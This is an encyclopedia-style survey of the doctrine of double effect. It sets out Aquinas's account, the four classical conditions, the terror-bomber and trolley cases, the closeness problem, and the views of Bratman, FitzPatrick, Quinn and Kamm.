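# The doctrine of double effect: intended harm, foreseen harm and proportionality

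## What does the doctrine of double effect say?

The doctrine of double effect is the principle in moral philosophy that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed it between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, mostly to settle hard cases about killing. In the twentieth century, secular philosophers took it up in arguments about abortion, war and the care of the dying.

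The usual illustration comes from war. A terror bomber bombs a city so that the enemy government, afraid of more slaughter, will surrender. A tactical bomber attacks a military facility, knowing that the blast will also kill nearby civilians. Even if both pilots expect the same number of civilian deaths with equal certainty, most people think that the terror bomber acts wrongly but that the tactical bomber might not. Defenders of the doctrine say this is because the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths, whereas the tactical bomber's would work just as well if the neighbourhood were empty. The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) that it is almost impossible to fight a modern war without harming civilians, which is also what terrorists do, so someone who sees no difference between the pilots seems to have to choose between pacifism and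 condoning terrorism.

In this debate, a means is anything an agent brings about because it helps to produce her end. She intends her means as well as her end, even when she regrets the means. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) gave the example of confining dangerous people for everyone's safety, which we may be sorry to do but still intend. A side effect is a result that the agent foresees but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. It is hard to say exactly where the line between means and side effects falls, and the next section discusses this question.

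### Aquinas on self-defence

Most accounts begin with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and one article of his *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 64, article 7), available in English as CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Aquinas had to deal with an awkward authority, Augustine, who had written that he did not agree that a man may kill another to avoid being killed, unless he is a soldier or holds public office.

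Aquinas replied that "Nothing hinders one act from having two effects", only one of which the agent intends. The agent's intention determines what kind of act it is morally, and effects outside that intention are accidental to the act. Self-defence has two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker. A person who aims to save his own life does nothing unlawful, since it is natural for everything to keep itself in being. Aquinas added that an act done with a good intention may still be unlawful "if it be out of proportion to the end", so a man who uses more violence than he needs does wrong. If he uses only moderate force, he need not hold back to spare his attacker, because a person has a greater duty to look after his own life than someone else's.

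Aquinas's proportionality limit on self-defense rules out using more force than the end requires. If a shove would stop the attacker, using a knife is disproportionate, however much the defender's life is worth. In *Double Effect, Principle or Doctrine of*, an encyclopedia entry on bioethics, Aulisio doubts that Aquinas meant to weigh good effects against bad ones at all, though later moralists read him as doing so.

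Aquinas allowed some intended killing. A private person may not intend to kill in self-defence, but a soldier or an officer of the law may, provided he does it for the common good and not out of private spite.

Scholars disagree about whether this is the modern doctrine. If "intend" in the article covers only a person's ultimate end, Aquinas was allowing the defender to kill as a means to safety, so long as he does not want the death for its own sake. That rule would be much looser than the modern one. Several early modern theologians read him this way, and the Jesuit Vicente Alonso defended the reading at length in 1937. Another Jesuit, Joseph Mangan, replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) that in the passage about soldiers, Aquinas says an official *intends* a killing which he carries out for the common good. That killing is a means, so the word must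 cover means too. This looks like a good textual argument, but it leaves a puzzle about self-defence, since in many fights the defender seems to survive *because* the attacker dies.

Aquinas was also writing about attackers, not bystanders. Weiss (2017) argues that he would have condemned the foreseeable killing of innocent people whether or not the killer intended it. If so, Aquinas's view does not support the tactical bomber. Mangan credits Cardinal Cajetan, who wrote a commentary on the *Summa* at the start of the sixteenth century, with first explicitly extending double effect to innocent people. In 1647 a theologian of the Salamanca Carmelites treated double effect in terms general enough to cover all of morality, and the French Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury put it into its modern form in a textbook of 1850.

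### The four conditions

Mangan's list has become one of the two standard statements. A person may perform an act that she foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four things are true together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. She intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. She has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

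*Double Effect, Principle of* (Connell, 1967), an entry in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, gives the other standard statement of the doctrine. The two statements differ in important ways.

Condition 1 excludes acts that are wrong regardless of their consequences. James Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, gives torture and enslavement as examples. A slaveholder cannot justify himself by saying that he aims only at a good harvest and merely foresees his workers' misery, because condition 1 already rules out enslaving people. Murphy also points out that the doctrine presupposes such prohibitions and cannot prove them. It therefore cannot settle whether lying or abortion is wrong in itself.

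Condition 2 forbids welcoming the harm as something to aim at. Connell gives the example of a book censor who has to read obscene passages and cannot help having certain thoughts. He may let them come, but he may not take deliberate pleasure in them. Connell writes that the agent "may not positively will the bad effect", and Murphy objects that this sounds like a ban on *wanting* it, as if regret were enough to clear a person. Mangan's word, "intended", refers to the agent's plan instead of their feelings. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe likewise thought it nonsense for someone to claim that he does not intend the means he has chosen, in a passage reprinted in First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*. Connell's version also includes a useful clause that Mangan's list lacks, which says that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Later writers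 have enlarged this into a minimisation condition, which requires the agent to look for less harmful options and accept some burden to reduce the harm.

Condition 3 rules out causing the harm as a means to the good. Gury's strict example was that one may not lie even to save a man's life, because the lie would be the means of saving him. By contrast, Mangan and Connell both use a story from the First Book of Maccabees in which Eleazar, a Jewish soldier, runs under an elephant that he believes is carrying the enemy king and stabs it, knowing that it will crush him as it falls. His act meets the condition because his sword brings the animal down and his death contributes nothing. The condition concerns the order of causes, so a bad effect may come first in time as long as the good effect does not depend on it.

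Condition 4, the proportionality condition, rules out side effects that are too bad for the good they accompany. Connell allowed an air raid on an important military target if it killed a comparatively small number of civilians, but condemned the same raid if the deaths were out of proportion to the military gain. A later section discusses how one might measure proportionality.

Conditions 2 and 3 overlap, because a person who intends an end also intends her means to it. Aulisio reports that most contemporary writers therefore reduce the list to two requirements: the agent must not intend the harm as an end or as a means, and there must be a proportionate reason for bringing it about. Proportionality is considered only if the act meets the requirement about intention.

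### A ban or a heavier burden

That last rule belongs to the absolutist version of the doctrine, which the Catholic theologians held. It says that certain intended harms, above all the killing of an innocent person, are wrong whatever the benefit. Connell accepted that a doctor may therefore not directly kill a fetus even to save the mother's life. Foot raised a harder case, in which mother and child will both die if the doctor does nothing, and he can save the mother only by killing the child. An absolutist must say that the doctor should let both die, and Foot thought this a serious objection to the view.

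The non-absolutist version keeps the distinction between intended and foreseen harm but does not forbid all intended harm. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, held that the choices the doctrine disfavors are harder to justify than others, and McMahan describes a stronger presumption against harm that the agent intends. Suppose destroying an arms factory would save a thousand lives, and this is enough to justify fifty civilian deaths as a side effect. A non-absolutist can think that saving a thousand lives would not justify killing the same fifty people as a means, but that saving a hundred thousand might. Non-absolutists don't have to defend a sharp line, but they do have to give some account of how much more justification intended harm requires.

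Murphy doubts that the doctrine has any use without absolute prohibitions, although he thinks Quinn's revision is probably an exception. Aulisio disagrees, arguing that any morality that limits the pursuit of good results by reference to what people intend can use the distinction, whether or not its limits have exceptions. Aulisio seems to be right. The claim that the terror bomber needs a far stronger justification than the tactical bomber is substantial, and many people who reject all absolute prohibitions would dispute it.

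Both versions are about which acts are permissible, meaning only that they are not wrong. The tactical raid can be permissible without being a duty or the best thing the pilot could have done.

### The other standard cases

Philosophers test the doctrine on a small stock of paired examples, and the same ones come up again and again.

In the medical pair, a terminally ill man is in constant pain. In one case his doctor keeps raising a morphine drip to control the pain, aware that this may shorten his life. In the other the patient asks to die, and the doctor gives him a lethal injection of the same drug. Both doctors want to end his suffering. Only the second does it by killing him. (The example owes a good deal to a mistaken belief about how often properly dosed morphine hastens death, but the logic of the pair does not depend on the pharmacology.)

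The pregnancy pair comes from Catholic hospital ethics. A pregnant woman has aggressive uterine cancer, and surgeons remove her uterus, which kills the fetus. Another pregnant woman has life-threatening high blood pressure that an abortion would relieve. Catholic moralists have traditionally allowed the hysterectomy and forbidden the abortion. They reason that removing the diseased organ saves the first woman, whereas the death of the fetus saves the second. Many people who accept the distinction between the two bombers find this application of it baffling. Foot reported that non-Catholics often thought it sheer sophistry.

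Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a riot and save five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. She pointed out that if the man on the track clung to the side of the tunnel and survived, the driver would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar", whereas a judge whose victim proved hard to hang would have to find another way to kill him.

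Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) contains the versions of the problem that most people now know. In the switch case, a passer-by can divert a trolley from five people onto one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw the switch, and everybody she asked thought the push was wrong. One rough test for separating the cases is to imagine that the one person had vanished just beforehand. Throwing the switch would still save the five, but there would be nobody to push. Thomson found this test too simple and explained her verdicts by the victims' rights. In a later paper, she changed her mind and concluded that the passer-by may not throw the switch. A defender of the doctrine can accept this conclusion, because the fact that the one death is a side effect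 removes only one objection to throwing the switch, and others may remain.

### Three misreadings

Under the doctrine, a harm that is foreseen but not intended still needs a sufficient justification. Foot illustrates this with two crimes. Merchants sell cooking oil that they know is poisonous, and people die. Some gravediggers who are short of work distribute the same oil to create more funerals. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but both groups are murderers. The doctrine gives no reason to think the merchants any better, since earning a living could never justify those deaths even as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* adds that no one may treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if they sincerely aim only to relieve the pain.

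The doctrine also differs from the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The two often coincide, since people tend to aim at the harm they do and merely accept the harm they allow, but not always. Foot's tram driver kills the man on the track without aiming at his death. Someone who refuses food to a beggar because a laboratory needs bodies only allows a death, but does aim at it. Foot treated the two distinctions as competing explanations of our judgments in these cases. She came to believe that the difference between inflicting injury and failing to give aid explains most of them, and that intention plays a minor part.

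The last misreading treats the doctrine as a ban on every harmful means. In practice its defenders apply it to grave harms, chiefly the killing of people who have not agreed to die and do not stand to gain. The doctrine needs some such restriction because harm is sometimes a permissible means. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life uses its loss as a means, since removing the leg is how the surgeon stops the disease. A dentist may probe a tooth to find out where it hurts. Neither does wrong or needs a special excuse. In both cases the person harmed also benefits and has normally agreed to the procedure, unlike the terror bomber's civilian victims.

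## What counts as intending a harm?

The doctrine can separate the terror bomber from the tactical bomber only if the first intends the civilian deaths and the second does not. We must also be able to establish this before we judge either pilot, or the argument is circular. *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney 2006) uses the term "backsolving" for first deciding which acts are wrong, then sorting their effects into intended and merely foreseen so that the doctrine gives the same answer. Backsolving is tempting because people more readily call a harm intentional when they disapprove of it (a later section describes the experiments).

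Everyday speech uses similar words for two notions of intention. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff discusses a man called Barrett, who tried to free his friends from jail by exploding a bomb against the prison wall and killed twelve people living nearby. Suppose Barrett was certain that people would die. Duff thinks he still did not act with the intention of killing anyone, because he wanted a hole in the wall and the deaths did not help to make one. But Duff also thinks Barrett killed those people *intentionally*, meaning that he has to answer for their deaths, because the prospect of them was a reason not to plant the bomb. Jeremy Bentham used the term "oblique intention" for effects like these, which an agent expects but does not act in order to produce. The doctrine needs the narrower notion, which covers only what someone acts in order to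 bring about.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed a much wider notion of intention. If a hunter shoots a stag knowing that the shot will also kill the king, on Chisholm's view he intends the combined result, and the king's death is at least part of what he intends. If the doctrine used that notion, every foreseen harm would count as intended, and the doctrine could not excuse any of them as side effects. Duff prefers to say that such a person intends one thing *despite* another.

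### Bratman's three marks

Much of the debate relies on Michael Bratman's account of intention. His *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) treated intentions as parts of plans that guide what we do later. His 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* applied this account to two bombers, in a passage that Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes at length. One pilot plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the population. The other plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door.

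Bratman's first mark of intention is that it sets problems for further planning. Someone who intends to visit her sister on Sunday has to work out how to get there. The terror bomber has to work out when the children will be in the school and which bombs will kill them. The tactical bomber has to work out how to hit the plant, but he does not have to work out how to kill the children.

The second mark of an intention is that it rules out conflicting plans. A troop movement might help the war effort in other ways but also prompt the enemy to evacuate the children. The terror bomber has to reject the movement or give up his raid, because he needs the children to be there. The tactical bomber can welcome the movement and still bomb the plant.

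The third mark of an intention is that it guides effort. If the terror bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another building, he will try to find that building and fly there. The tactical bomber will continue to the plant and may be relieved that the children have moved.

So the deaths have all three marks in the terror bomber's plan and none in the tactical bomber's. This is a good result for the doctrine, because we can apply the test without first deciding which pilot acts wrongly.

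Bratman argues that the tactical bomber does not intend the children's deaths, even though he has weighed them against the value of destroying the plant and chosen the whole package, because weighing a cost does not make it part of the plan. The bomber does not look for ways to secure the deaths, avoid other projects that would prevent them, or adjust his flying to bring them about. Delaney agrees, and thinks that a theory on which we intend every significant thing we knowingly choose would hide the difference between the pilots.

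Di Nucci also asks where the difference in intention could come from if both pilots want to win and both believe that destroying the plant will weaken the enemy, that killing the children will weaken the enemy, and that neither can happen without the other. On Bratman's account, the difference comes from the plan each pilot settles on, since an intention is a commitment, and two people with the same beliefs and desires can commit themselves differently. But if a pilot would be equally happy with either plan and never has to choose between them, there may be no fact about which one he is carrying out. Bratman allows that the tactical bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. The three marks describe a pilot's plan, which may tell us little about his character.

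### The failure test

Duff offers a quicker test, which is whether the agent would regard her action as a failure if the effect did not occur. If she would, she intended the effect, and if not, it was a side effect. Duff imagines a teacher giving an essay the failing grade it deserves. The student, Pat, has annoyed him all term, and he foresees that the grade will hurt her and is glad of it. But if Pat shrugs off the grade, he has still done what he set out to do, so he does not intend to hurt her.

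The test has to cover means as well as ends, but it seems to give the wrong answer about some means. Suppose a swindler writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow, and Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The swindler has got what he wanted without deceiving her, so the test seems to imply that he never intended to deceive her, which is absurd. Duff replies that we must apply the test by what the swindler believed when he posted the letter. He thought then that he would get the money only by deceiving her, so given that belief, his plan would fail if he didn't deceive her.

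We also have to distinguish a plan's failure from evidence that it failed. If the tactical bomber heard that everyone near the plant had survived, he might conclude that his bombs had missed. That doesn't show that he intended the deaths, because the neighbours' survival would not itself spoil his plan. With these repairs the test works well on ordinary cases, and computer scientists have tried to write computable versions of it for machines, as a later section explains.

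We can test whether someone intends a harm by considering whether their plan would fail without it. This test is unreliable when the harm is closely tied to the means but we can still describe the plan without mentioning the harm. A terror bomber can truthfully say that his plan would still work if his victims only seemed to die.

### The closeness problem

Jonathan Bennett gave the terror bomber this defence in lectures published in 1981. To demoralise the enemy, the bomber needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends, but he does not need them to *be* dead. If they came back to life after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. The bomber therefore claims that he intends only that they seem dead, and merely foresees that they will die.

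FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, replies that this bomber has left out a step. The bomber has no special bombs that would merely knock the civilians out, so he plans to make them look dead by killing them. He drops the bombs to kill people, kills them to make them look dead, and makes them look dead to demoralise the enemy. The deaths are therefore a means to demoralising the enemy. The possibility of a miracle shows only that he does not want the deaths for their own sake. Delaney gives much the same reply, and it seems right as long as the bomber relies on the deaths to produce the appearance.

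But the bomber can then say that he makes the civilians look dead by hitting them with bombs, and that he intends the impact but not the death that follows from it. FitzPatrick regards this as sophistry too, but admits that it is harder to expose.

Delaney reports a case from the philosopher Mark Johnston in which the civilian deaths contribute nothing to the attackers' goal. An enemy leader is hiding in an impregnable fortress, where his only view of the war is a set of screens showing whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. He will surrender once he sees the explosions, so the attackers set off the bombs, and he surrenders. The explosions alone produce the surrender, so nobody even has to look dead. Yet the attack looks like terror bombing if anything does.

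Foot had raised the same difficulty in her 1967 paper with a story about cave explorers. A large man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping his companions behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might say that they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would have considerable difficulty saying how close a harm must be to what we aim at before it counts as part of our aim. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote Foot's passage in full in *Quinn on Double Effect*.

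The problem arose in practice in Catholic medical ethics over craniotomy, an operation in which a doctor crushes the skull of a fetus during an obstructed labour to save the mother. Traditional moralists forbade it but allowed the removal of a cancerous uterus with a fetus inside. Yet the surgeon who performs a craniotomy needs only to make the skull smaller, so the death seems to be as much a side effect as it is in the hysterectomy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw no difference in intention between the two. One can also argue that both surgeons intend the death because it is inseparable from what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites defenders of each reading and reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

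The trouble arises because intentions are fine-grained, so a person can intend something under one description and not under another. Someone who doesn't know his wine is poisoned can intend to drink the wine without intending to drink poison. The puzzle cases extend this to people who do know. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss imagines a man who has instructions to break into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. At his trial he explains that he intended to kill a mammal, and that its being human was irrelevant to him. Stuchlik (2021) states the objection in *The Closeness Problem*. In almost any situation an agent need not intend harm, so the doctrine fails to rule out many objectionable acts unless we add a criterion of excessive closeness. Such a criterion is very hard to find.

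### Accepting the strict verdicts

Some defenders do without one and accept the strict verdicts. McMahan illustrates their view with a person who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Modern followers of Aquinas say that she can intend just to incapacitate him, even though she is certain the flames will kill him. This solves the last section's puzzle of how Aquinas could forbid private individuals to intend an attacker's death and still let them use lethal force.

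The strict view has other attractions. It treats intention as purely psychological, with no special rule for hard cases, and it lets absolutists permit the doctor to act in Foot's case, where mother and child will both die unless the doctor kills the child. If the doctor intends only to reduce the size of the child's skull, an absolute ban on intended killing doesn't apply to her.

The drawback is that the explorers with the dynamite don't intend to kill anyone either, and neither do the attackers in Johnston's case. A defender can still condemn them on other grounds, such as that they violate the victims' rights or cause disproportionate harm. But if those grounds are enough to condemn a nuclear attack on civilians carried out to frighten a government, it is hard to see why we needed the doctrine to condemn the terror bomber. Foot thought that allowing the excuse that the deaths weren't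 intended would make nonsense of the distinction from the beginning.

### Counting close harms as intended

FitzPatrick tries to supply the missing criterion. He proposes that a harm is too close to the means for an agent to intend one without the other when the relation between them is *constitutive* and not merely causal. Turning the trolley causes the death of the man on the side track, but the trolley's being turned and the man's being killed are separate states of affairs. When the dynamite goes off, the man's being blown to bits *is* his being killed, not a cause of it. FitzPatrick compares the explorers to someone who aims at a spot on a target and claims not to be aiming at the target.

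FitzPatrick compares states of affairs rather than acts because many philosophers think that if I turn a trolley and thereby kill someone, my turning it and my killing him are the same act under two descriptions. If sameness of act were enough to make a harm too close, the person who throws the switch would intend the death, just as the explorers do. FitzPatrick's criterion also does not depend on how likely the harm is. The person at the switch may be certain that the man will die, but the death is still a separate result.

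The account gives plausible results in several harder cases. In one, a woman cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he will bleed to death the next day because there is no doctor. The cut and the death are separate events, so she can intend the cut without intending the death. Crushing a fetus's skull constitutes killing or seriously injuring the fetus, but FitzPatrick argues that removing a pregnant woman's uterus does not, because the operation is on a different object and the fetus's death is a further event. He compares the removal to pulling away a plank that someone happens to be standing on.

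Conventional relations raise a problem for FitzPatrick's account. Suppose a university's rules make any student with an F ineligible for financial aid. The F then constitutes ineligibility, but a teacher who hates the rule can surely give a deserved F without intending that the student lose her money. FitzPatrick answers by restricting his account to natural relations, since when the relation is conventional the teacher can say that the loss of aid is somebody else's doing. That may be true, but it concerns who is responsible for the result and doesn't explain why the explorers must intend what their act constitutes when the teacher need not.

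FitzPatrick's treatment of area bombing raises another difficulty. He considers a pilot who flattens a whole district to kill one militant in it. FitzPatrick says that obliterating an area constitutes destroying its occupants, much as erasing a computer file erases the text in it, so the pilot cannot claim that he merely foresees the civilian deaths. He says the same about attacks on a military bunker that contains human shields. But the shields are no use to the attacker, who would much prefer an empty bunker. FitzPatrick grants that the pilot's act still differs morally from terror bombing, because the pilot acts despite the civilians and does not use them. If so, the moral difference seems to depend largely on whether the agent uses his victims, and not on whether he intends their deaths.

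Johnston's case is even harder for FitzPatrick. The flash on the leader's screen comes before the deaths and is a different event. By the standard that separates Monday's cut from Tuesday's death, then, the attackers don't intend to kill. FitzPatrick could describe their means as the destruction of the cities, but they need only the flash.

Delaney would rather leave closeness unanalysed. He argues that a rational person who intends to explode nuclear weapons over civilians either thereby intends to kill them or must also intend to. He thinks we recognise such connections by a "felt closeness". Nobody has reduced this to a precise rule, which is the main reason he supports the notion only with reservations. FitzPatrick also concedes that there are grey areas, but says that dusk doesn't stop us from telling day from night. That is a fair reply about borderline cases, but it doesn't address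 Johnston's case, which was supposed to be clear.

The philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the proposed criteria in *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015) and concluded that all of them fail. They argued that however a defender ties the harm to the means, one can describe the agent's intention finely enough to leave the harm out. They took the repeated failures as strong evidence that the problem has no solution, and that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm does not matter morally in itself. They also rejected the idea, discussed in the next section, that the doctrine rests on a duty not to aim at evil. They still accepted the contrast between the bombers and, following Quinn's lead, proposed to explain it by a related principle that does not mention intended harm.

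### Direct agency

Quinn proposed asking whether the agent intends to involve the victims in something, rather than whether he intends the harm. Harmful agency is direct when the agent involves people in something on purpose, his plan works "precisely by way of their being so involved", and the involvement is at least part of what harms them. It is indirect when he intends nothing of that kind for them, or when what he intends for them does not contribute to their harm. Quinn thought direct agency harder to justify because it treats people as available for the agent's purposes. He also limited the principle to cases where the agent violates the victim's rights.

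This deals with most of the puzzles. Bennett's bomber may not need the civilians to die, but he does need to bomb them. The explorers need to blow the man out of the hole, and the surgeon needs to crush the fetus's skull. Each of these agents deliberately involves the victim, and that involvement does the harm. A surgeon who performs a hysterectomy, however, has no plans for the fetus and would operate in the same way if it were not there.

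Quinn's definition is narrower than it may look. Bennett objected that it would condemn us for isolating patients with an infectious disease until protective masks arrive, if we know that they will be beyond a cure by then. We do deliberately involve them in a quarantine. But FitzPatrick points out that the disease kills them, not the quarantine, and we have no use for their having the disease.

Fischer and colleagues describe a harder case for Quinn. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, but Sam is sitting there. Jack gets him to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing on the road and that one of them will kill Sam. Sam's death is of no use to Jack, and Fischer and colleagues think it is a clear example of a side effect. Yet Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose, and Sam dies as a result, so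 Quinn has to call this direct agency. Quinn could reply that Jack only needed Sam to be out of the library and that the fatal drive was incidental, but Bennett's bomber can likewise say that he only needed the civilians to look dead and that the fatal bombs were incidental. To count the bombing as direct agency but not Jack's lie, Quinn would need to say how closely the harm must be connected to the useful involvement, which is the closeness problem again.

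Quinn could accept the verdict on Jack. Jack manipulates Sam for his own convenience, and it would not threaten the doctrine if this turned out to be worse than merely failing to protect him. Fischer and colleagues give other examples that seem easier to answer. In one, we save valuable books by sending the unsuspecting Mary to carry off a bomb, which kills her. In another, we save the books by carrying the bomb to the table where she is working, and it kills her there. Quinn's view implies that the second is easier to justify, which Fischer and colleagues find implausible. But the pair has the same structure as the footbridge and switch cases, and nobody thinks that saving books could justify killing Mary in either way. If the bomb threatened five people instead of books, it would be less obvious that the two acts were morally equivalent.

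FitzPatrick objects that Quinn's account also misses some cases. A bomber plans to trick the enemy government by destroying a city that its people have secretly evacuated. At the last minute he learns that they have returned, and he bombs it anyway. He has no use for their presence, so on Quinn's account his agency is indirect. FitzPatrick thinks this attack belongs with ordinary terror bombing. A defender of Quinn could class it with monstrously disproportionate tactical raids instead, and it's not clear that this would lose anything important. Johnston's case is more awkward for Quinn. He had answered a similar case, from David Lewis, by saying that the bomber does involve the civilians, because he explodes bombs over them. Fischer and colleagues respond with a bomber whose approach to the city triggers an optical illusion, which persuades the enemy leaders before the bombs fall. This bomber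 has no use even for the explosions, and it seems odd that this should make the killing easier to justify.

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros also tries to do without closeness, in *Wrongful Intentions without Closeness* (2015). His earlier book *The Ends of Harm* (2011) argued that harming people as a means is wrong because it makes them serve goals they have no duty to serve. On an approach like this, it matters little whether the explorers need the trapped man to die or only to be out of the way, since either way they force him to bear harm so that they can escape. The emphasis on duty also helps with attackers, who may have a duty to bear harm so that their victims don't. But the more the verdict depends on people's duties to each other, the less it depends on the structure of the agent's plan.

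### Surgeons and soldiers

Direct agency includes some acts that nobody wants to condemn. A surgeon performs a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise certainly die, and the patient dies. Defenders of the doctrine have often said that the surgeon foresaw the risk without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that she chose the operation because it carried a lower risk of death than doing nothing, so imposing that risk was her way of trying to save him. She did not intend his death, but she deliberately involved him in something dangerous to achieve her purpose, and it killed him. The same goes for a parent who throws a child from a burning building, hoping that the child will survive the fall.

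The other standard example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Defenders of the doctrine have traditionally said that, unlike someone who commits suicide, he merely foresees his own death. But he uses his body to absorb the blast, and Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved him onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm to him as a means. The physical plan is the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how the harm could be part of the means in one and a side effect in the other.

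Quinn does not have to object to these cases, because he restricts the doctrine to rights violations. The patient has agreed to the operation, and the soldier does not violate his own rights. FitzPatrick uses the same restriction to defend Quinn against Bennett's example of a man who swims out through a storm with a line to save a ship's crew, and notes that tying the line to an unwilling man would be different. Without the restriction, even a commander who orders soldiers into battle in a just war would be guilty of harmful direct agency. The restriction is reasonable, but it changes the explanation of why the heroic soldier's act is permissible. The act was supposed to be permissible because he did not intend harm. On Quinn's version it is permissible because it violates no one's rights, so the doctrine no longer explains its permissibility.

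### The loop case and triple effect

Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop case is a problem for the doctrine even if we solve the closeness problem. As in the switch case, a trolley is heading for five people and a passer-by can divert it onto a side track where there is one man. But this side track curves round and rejoins the main line on the far side of the five. If the man were not there, the trolley would go round the loop and kill them from behind. It stops only because it hits him. Thomson thought that if we may divert the trolley in the switch case, a few extra metres of track could hardly make it wrong to divert it here.

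On the failure test, the passer-by in the loop case intends the trolley to hit the man, since her plan fails if it misses him. His death, or at least his being hit, seems to be as much a means as it is in the footbridge case. So if she may divert the trolley, the doctrine counts against a permissible act in the same way as it counts against pushing the man off the bridge. A defender of the doctrine can conclude that diverting the trolley is wrong. Frances Kamm proposed instead that the passer-by does not intend the man to be hit.

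Kamm distinguishes acting *because* an effect will occur from acting *in order that* it occur. In her example, I want my friends to have fun, but I would not hold a party if I expected to clean up alone. I hold one because I believe my friends will feel indebted to me and help clean up, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Their sense of debt removes an objection to the party that the party itself creates.

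Kamm reads the loop case in the same way. The passer-by turns the trolley to remove the threat it poses as it heads towards the five. Turning it creates a new threat, since it will now come at them from behind. She goes ahead because she knows that the man's body will stop it, but her aim is to remove the first threat. Kamm calls the resulting principle the doctrine of triple effect, because it adds a third kind of effect, those we act because of, to those we intend and those we merely foresee. On this view, it can be permissible to act because a harm will occur even where it would be wrong to act in order that it occur.

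Bratman's marks give some support to this. If the man were about to climb off the track, someone who intended the trolley to hit him would have a reason to hold him there. Kamm's passer-by can turn the trolley only if she expects it to hit him, but she need not be willing to do anything more to make sure it does. Someone on the footbridge, by contrast, has to put the man in the trolley's path.

But if she can choose between two loops, one with a man on it and one empty, she will pick the first because the man is on it, since the empty loop is useless. This looks very much like letting the hit guide her planning, which is a mark of intention.

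Kamm also applies the principle to war. A pilot considers bombing a munitions plant that the enemy would normally rebuild at once, which would make the raid pointless. But the raid will also kill children nearby, and their grieving parents will be unable to rebuild the plant. Kamm thinks the pilot may be permitted to bomb the plant because the children will die, as long as he does not bomb it in order to kill them. People who readily accept her account of the loop case may hesitate here, since the raid's success depends on the same kind of grief that the terror bomber sets out to cause.

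## Why might intending a harm be worse than foreseeing it?

Even if we can tell what each bomber intends, we still need a reason to think the difference matters. Both raids kill the same number of civilians, and the pilots are equally sure that they will. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett pointed out that this makes the doctrine unusual. Normally, if it is worse to intend one thing than another, that is because the first thing is worse. Intending a murder is worse than intending a theft because murder is worse than theft. Here the deaths are equally bad, so the doctrine's defenders have to find the moral difference in the intention, which Bennett thought odd but not absurd.

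### Prohibitions we can always keep

Anscombe thought that Christian ethics needed the distinction between intended and foreseen harm because Christianity forbids some acts whatever their consequences. In a passage that First Things reprints, she imagines that an innocent person will die unless she does something wicked. If she were as responsible for the foreseen results of refusing as for what she does, refusing would make her a murderer. She could only weigh one evil against another, and the absolute prohibitions would no longer hold.

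The Catholic philosophers Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis built a more general theory around this thought, which Moschella (2023) defends in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The core of it is an argument about which rules people can keep:

1. Some harms, such as the killing of an innocent person, fall under rules that have no exceptions.
2. A rule without exceptions makes sense only if people can always keep it.
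3. Nobody could always keep a rule against every foreseen harm, because every choice damages or neglects something of value.
4. Anyone can keep a rule against *intending* certain harms, by refusing every plan that includes them.
5. So the rules without exceptions must govern what we intend, and not everything we foresee.

Moschella illustrates the third premise with a scholar who turns down a dinner invitation to work on a paper. She slightly damages a friendship, but going to dinner would harm the paper. Sophie Grace Chappell, in *What have I done?*, adds that if pure consequentialism were true, our responsibility for what we fail to prevent would have no limit. A terrorist could then rightly say that the authorities had left him no alternative.

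This argument gives someone who rejects its first premise no reason to accept the doctrine. If a rule has exceptions, a person who faces two evils can use them, so she won't be forced to break the rule. Boyle accepted this, arguing in 1991 that believers in exceptionless rules need the doctrine and that versions of it without such rules have no justification.

An absolute rule against *doing* harm would deal with Anscombe's example just as well, because the example concerns a refusal to act, and we could nearly always keep that rule by doing nothing. But the rule would forbid the tactical raid, and probably any road-building programme in which we expect a few workers to die. Someone who wants absolute rules but accepts such programmes has a good reason to forbid intended harm instead. This reason is about which rules people can live by, though, and doesn't explain what complaint the terror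 bomber's victims have that the tactical bomber's victims lack.

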